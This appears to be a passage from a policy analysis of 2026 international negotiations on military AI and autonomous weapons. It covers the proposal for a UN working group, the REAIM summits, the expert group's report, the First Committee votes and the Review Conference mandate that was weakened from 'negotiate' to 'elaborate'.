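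In the same explanation, however, the United States joined the consensus on the resolution that followed up the cyber OEWG, although it dissociated itself from five paragraphs of that group's final report and complained about references to gender. So the administration can tolerate a UN process on a digital technology with military uses. But the cyber talks began long before it took office, and it may find it easier to stay in an existing process than to accept a new one on a technology it wants to keep away from the UN.

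A consensus rule seems more likely to persuade Russia, which asked for one in its working paper, but it would narrow the agenda. Russia is willing to discuss definitions, existing international law and voluntary confidence-building measures, but considers it "inappropriate" even to bring in concepts such as the reliability and explainability of AI systems. The design of responsible systems, one of the topics that states proposed for the OEWG, would be very hard to pursue on those terms. If the United States stayed away, the other members would have accepted a Russian veto without gaining American participation.

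Vestner and Cleobury concede that the absence of the United States would weaken a UN process's claim to be universal, but they argue that a process is universal if every state can take part, whether or not all of them do. They add that the United States could join later. This is a good answer to the charge that an OEWG would be illegitimate, because otherwise any state could make a UN body less legitimate by refusing to attend. It does little to show that the group would be effective. American forces are among the heaviest users of the technology, and they would be under no pressure to follow recommendations that their government had no part in writing. REAIM also looks more universal by this test than Vestner and Cleobury suggest, since by their own account its summits are open to every state except Russia.

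### Geneva and Nairobi

Vestner and Cleobury have Geneva in mind for the OEWG and think the city may be becoming the permanent place for these discussions. The GGE already meets there. On the last day of the exchanges, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security there. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) lists the centre's work as research, dialogue and practical support, with planned products such as guidance for national defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms. In an invitation to a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan, UNIDIR (2026) said the centre is also meant to keep work going between summits and formal meetings. Vestner and Cleobury value the centre as a stable home for expertise that diplomats could use before and after an OEWG begins, but say it cannot replace talks between governments.

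A practical argument against Geneva is that the UN members with no mission there tend to have few diplomats to send. This matters if universality means that all states are able to take part. Vestner and Cleobury, whose centre is in Geneva, do not raise the point. Remote participation or travel funding could help, although Russia has already objected to the cost of a new group.

REAIM would continue alongside the OEWG. Some had expected the third summit to be the last, but Kenya announced on 19 June that it would host a fourth in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, TechArena (2026) reported. Vestner and Cleobury think the organisers will have to work out what the summits can add to a UN process. They suggest starting by giving countries of the Global South better access to the companies and researchers who develop the technology. Few of the large technology companies took an active part in the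 June meeting, which supports this suggestion.

Kenya's plans are close to that suggestion. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit* describes an agenda of regional training, checks on how prepared defence institutions are, and standards for buying AI responsibly. Kenya also wants developing countries to be able to audit military AI systems and to stop foreign companies or armed forces from using their territory as a testing ground. A defence ministry could apply much of this without waiting for the UN. The diplomatic drawback is that the states asking Russia to join an OEWG would still be running summits from which they had excluded it.

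### The human-rights critique

Joris and colleagues, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, focused less on the choice of forum than on what the June meeting neglected. They object that states discussed military AI as if it were separate from civilian AI, although armed forces often use general-purpose models and buy from companies that also serve civilians. The legal debate was mostly about humanitarian law. Delegations treated data as a neutral technical input, even when it came from mass surveillance or facial recognition, and rarely asked whether anyone had a legal basis for collecting it. They also gave little attention to companies' own responsibilities.

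Privacy International (2026) instead told the meeting that it wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including systems that only support human decisions, until international rules and safeguards are in place. It also asked companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. These demands go far beyond Vestner and Cleobury's recommendations. Their article does not discuss human rights law, and it leaves the role of civil society in the OEWG for later.

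India (2025) had already given the main legal reply in explaining its vote on the resolution. It supported the text but stated that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, that it accepts no human rights law obligations in such conflict, and that human rights are outside the First Committee's remit. Russia called the inclusion of human rights "counterproductive". An OEWG that worked by consensus could therefore adopt very little on human rights, and it might lose two important members if it pressed the subject.

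India's position does not answer the whole critique. Joris and colleagues point out that research, procurement and much data collection happen outside armed conflict, where human rights law ordinarily applies. When a government gathers biometric data in peacetime, the people in the database have a right to privacy, even if the government later uses the data to compile a target list. The strongest remaining reply is that UN human rights bodies are better suited to that question than a disarmament committee, and states such as India could not keep it off those bodies' agendas by citing the First Committee's remit.

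### The case for several forums

That reply is also an argument against holding all the talks in one forum. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, shares Vestner and Cleobury's worry about fragmentation but told UNIDIR's interviewer that the goal "is not a single, unified framework". He wants better coordination between the different efforts. Separate forums also give some protection if one is blocked. If all talks on military AI had been in the UNDC in April 2026, one government's objection would have halted all their formal work.

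Ong also argues in Small Wars Journal that defence officials may achieve more at their own conferences than diplomats do at the UN. The UN's disarmament tradition is to restrict weapons, which discourages armed forces that want to adopt AI quickly. A defence conference could start with small, practical projects between willing countries, for example on testing. She cites the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence officials, where discussions in 2025 about protecting undersea infrastructure led to an initiative on shared guiding principles a year later. This approach also suits the United States' stated preference for talks outside the UN.

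The best reply available to Vestner and Cleobury is that willing countries choose their own partners, and other states learn of the results afterwards. This is why Brazil, India and South Africa became wary of REAIM's norms, and Russia has a similar complaint about the summits. An OEWG would let the other states question and amend such work before anyone presented it as a global standard. Vestner and Cleobury also accept that there will never be "a perfect means of bringing the issue into one place", so their disagreement with Geiss is fairly small. They disagree more with Ong, who expects armed forces to cooperate more readily if the talks are held outside UN disarmament.

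## September to December 2026: what governments decided

### The expert group's final report

The GGE finished its three-year mandate on LAWS in the early hours of 5 September 2026, when it adopted a report by consensus. Human Rights Watch, a rights group that wants a treaty, called the result "significantly watered down" but found useful material in it. The report includes a description of LAWS and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international law. In it, states also affirm that compliance requires human control and judgment. The United States had argued in earlier talks that human control is useful guidance and not a legal requirement, so it seems to have partly conceded the point.

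The group removed other provisions even though most states supported them. It cut references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and it narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. It also dropped four technical qualities: predictability and reliability (whether a system does what its operators expect, and does so consistently), explainability (whether people can understand why it chose a target) and traceability (whether investigators can reconstruct what happened). Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the countries that insisted on these changes.

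Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a press report on how some of this happened. Its anonymous sources said that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Outsiders cannot easily check that timing, but the deletion fits Russia's objection to such concepts in its June working paper.

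The cuts matter for the problem of "nominal" control that the GCSP raised in 2024. An operator who cannot find out why a system picked a target has little basis for challenging the choice, and engineers settle much of how a system selects targets long before a commander activates it. However, humanitarian law has no separate rule requiring a weapon to be explainable, so states that consider existing law sufficient could see the deleted words as new obligations. Limiting the text to humanitarian law also leaves out human rights law, and with it most questions about police use.

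Human Rights Watch still thought the report was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and 76 states now supported starting them. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its parties, compared with the 42 states that had joined Brazil's statement a year earlier. A majority was not enough to open negotiations. The First Committee voted before the Review Conference met in November to decide what came next.

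### Two votes in the First Committee

The First Committee adopted the third resolution on AI in the military domain from South Korea and the Netherlands on 30 October. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it received 171 votes in favour, eight more than in 2025, and provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems received 163 votes, up from 156, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

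The committee has 193 members, so at most 22 states did not vote for the AIMD text and at most 30 did not vote for the LAWS text, including any that were absent. The totals do not show whether the United States and Russia, which voted against both resolutions in 2025, changed their positions.

It is unclear whether the structured dialogue is an OEWG, the format Vestner and Cleobury recommended in July. The General Assembly normally uses that name when it creates such a group, so the wording suggests a lighter format, though one that sounds more regular than the "informal exchanges" of June. If the dialogue is not an OEWG, the sponsors chose something between the two options in Vestner and Cleobury's Just Security article, which were to launch a working group in October or to wait.

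Work on AIMD was also growing outside the negotiations. On 20 October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced a forum for "actors from every relevant sector" within the institute's new centre in Geneva. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) calls it the first international forum of its kind, overlooking the REAIM summits. It also notes that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. UNIDIR's other plans were more specific. That week it was consulting defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors on voluntary guidelines for responsible conduct by industry. It was also starting separate work on the misuse of AI by armed groups.

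Geiss also said that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The American money slightly qualifies Vestner and Cleobury's view that the US administration would almost certainly not engage directly with a UN process on military AI. It suggests that Washington's hostility to the UN's role in military AI has limits, although contributing to a research centre commits a government to much less than attending talks, and the centre cannot adopt norms.

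### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed beforehand that it launch negotiations, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). By midweek, the number of states in favour of a binding instrument had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

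The most detailed account of the drafting comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. The text then changed as follows:

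| Time | Wording of the mandate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A full negotiating mandate |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the activity and its product are in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law | Still a protocol, but with new rules only "where appropriate" |
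| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | The product need no longer be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing on whether the instrument will be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears | No commitment to negotiate or to ban anything |

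On Thursday, drafters put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets to mark them as not yet agreed. The majority then looked for a version that Russia and the United States would not block. It could not outvote them, so it mostly had to offer concessions. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected a tactic, since it is hard to bargain with a negotiator who says his government has not authorized him to compromise. Either way, the compromises over "protocol" could not win Russia's agreement while the word "negotiate" remained.

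Russia had something to lose, because the GGE's mandate was about to expire and Russia wanted the group to continue. If the majority had refused every weak text, the talks in the CCW might have lapsed, and supporters of a treaty would have had a strong reason to leave. The majority accepted the weak text, perhaps because it wanted to keep the major military powers in the talks or doubted that it could quickly organise anything else.

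Løvold's account of the last night relies partly on what delegates told him about a closed meeting. He attributes the final objections to Russia, although his headline blames both countries. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces part of a report by the broadcaster Swissinfo, which names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. The result is not in dispute. The Associated Press also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

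### What the new mandate changes

Under the previous mandate, the GGE had to draw up the "elements of an instrument". Its new task is to elaborate the instrument itself, so complete success would now produce a finished text, which is the best argument for calling the result progress.

The verb "elaborate" is also less of a defeat than the struggle over it suggests, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. However, its mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's specifies only "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture of the two.

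Russia and the United States already had the veto that Løvold complains about over any move towards binding rules in the CCW, and they would have kept it under a full mandate. But they can now object earlier. Under a mandate for a protocol, a state that wanted to stop the work would have had to oppose particular rules, such as a ban on systems that nobody can control. Now it can first dispute whether the document should contain binding rules at all, and the two years may run out before the group settles that.

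### Two accounts of the same result

Switzerland gave the most positive assessment. In a statement that Ziegler quotes, its foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the conference, so the government had an interest in presenting it as a success. Thöni stressed that all 128 parties had agreed to start drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the outcome could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

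Thöni's point about participation is a reasonable defence of keeping the talks in the CCW. Russia and the United States have accepted a common drafting task and a date, which a treaty conference without them could not have achieved. But the two countries accepted the task only after the other states had removed nearly everything that would have constrained its outcome, which weakens the defence.

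Supporters of a treaty were disappointed. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said that states had postponed the problem for two more years. Max Tegmark, a machine learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a 14th year of talking about the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

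The effect of the delay depends on how fast the weapons spread. The Associated Press reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, but that armed forces have not introduced them widely. If that is still true in 2028, the delay may have done little harm. If many armed forces rely on such drones by then, they will probably resist restrictions they might have accepted earlier.

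### The forecasts and the results

In February, Vestner and Cleobury had expected that anything less than a mandate to negotiate binding law would lead to loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly. The mandate fell short of that, and some of the first reactions went in that direction. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem must now pursue legal rules "elsewhere". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

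These are the views of a campaigner and an academic, and neither named the Assembly. "Elsewhere" could equally mean a separate conference of willing states outside the UN. Meyer complained about the speed of diplomacy but did not propose another forum. The forecast therefore looks right about the dissatisfaction, but it is still uncertain whether governments will act on it through the Assembly. The 163 votes for the LAWS resolution do not show whether they will, because states cast them before they knew the result in Geneva.

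The timing also makes a quick move harder. The First Committee had already voted on LAWS when the Review Conference ended, and its next regular session is in autumn 2027. By then the GGE will be about halfway through its new mandate, and opponents of an Assembly process can argue that states should wait for it to finish. They could not have argued this if the conference had failed completely. In their forecast, Vestner and Cleobury distinguished only between a full mandate and anything weaker, and gave little weight to the possibility that a weak mandate would both provoke calls for a treaty and give hesitant governments a reason to ignore them.

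A similar problem affects their 2024 judgment that the Assembly was ready "to take over" if the GGE could not agree to start negotiations. States have now failed to agree on negotiations but have not abandoned the GGE. Austria and the other six sponsors of the original proposal would have to persuade governments to open a second set of talks on LAWS while the GGE was still drafting.

Vestner and Cleobury had also thought that if states took LAWS to the Assembly, they would be unlikely to accept another formal process there on AIMD. This was still untested in autumn 2026, because no Assembly negotiations on LAWS had begun. AIMD showed no sign of losing out, as its resolution gained votes and received more than the LAWS resolution. That may partly be because a dialogue on responsible use would commit governments to less than a treaty would. But AIMD now has its dialogue before LAWS has any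 negotiating process in the Assembly, so AIMD could instead take diplomats' time away from LAWS. Governments that do not want a LAWS treaty could cite the AIMD dialogue as a reason not to start another process.
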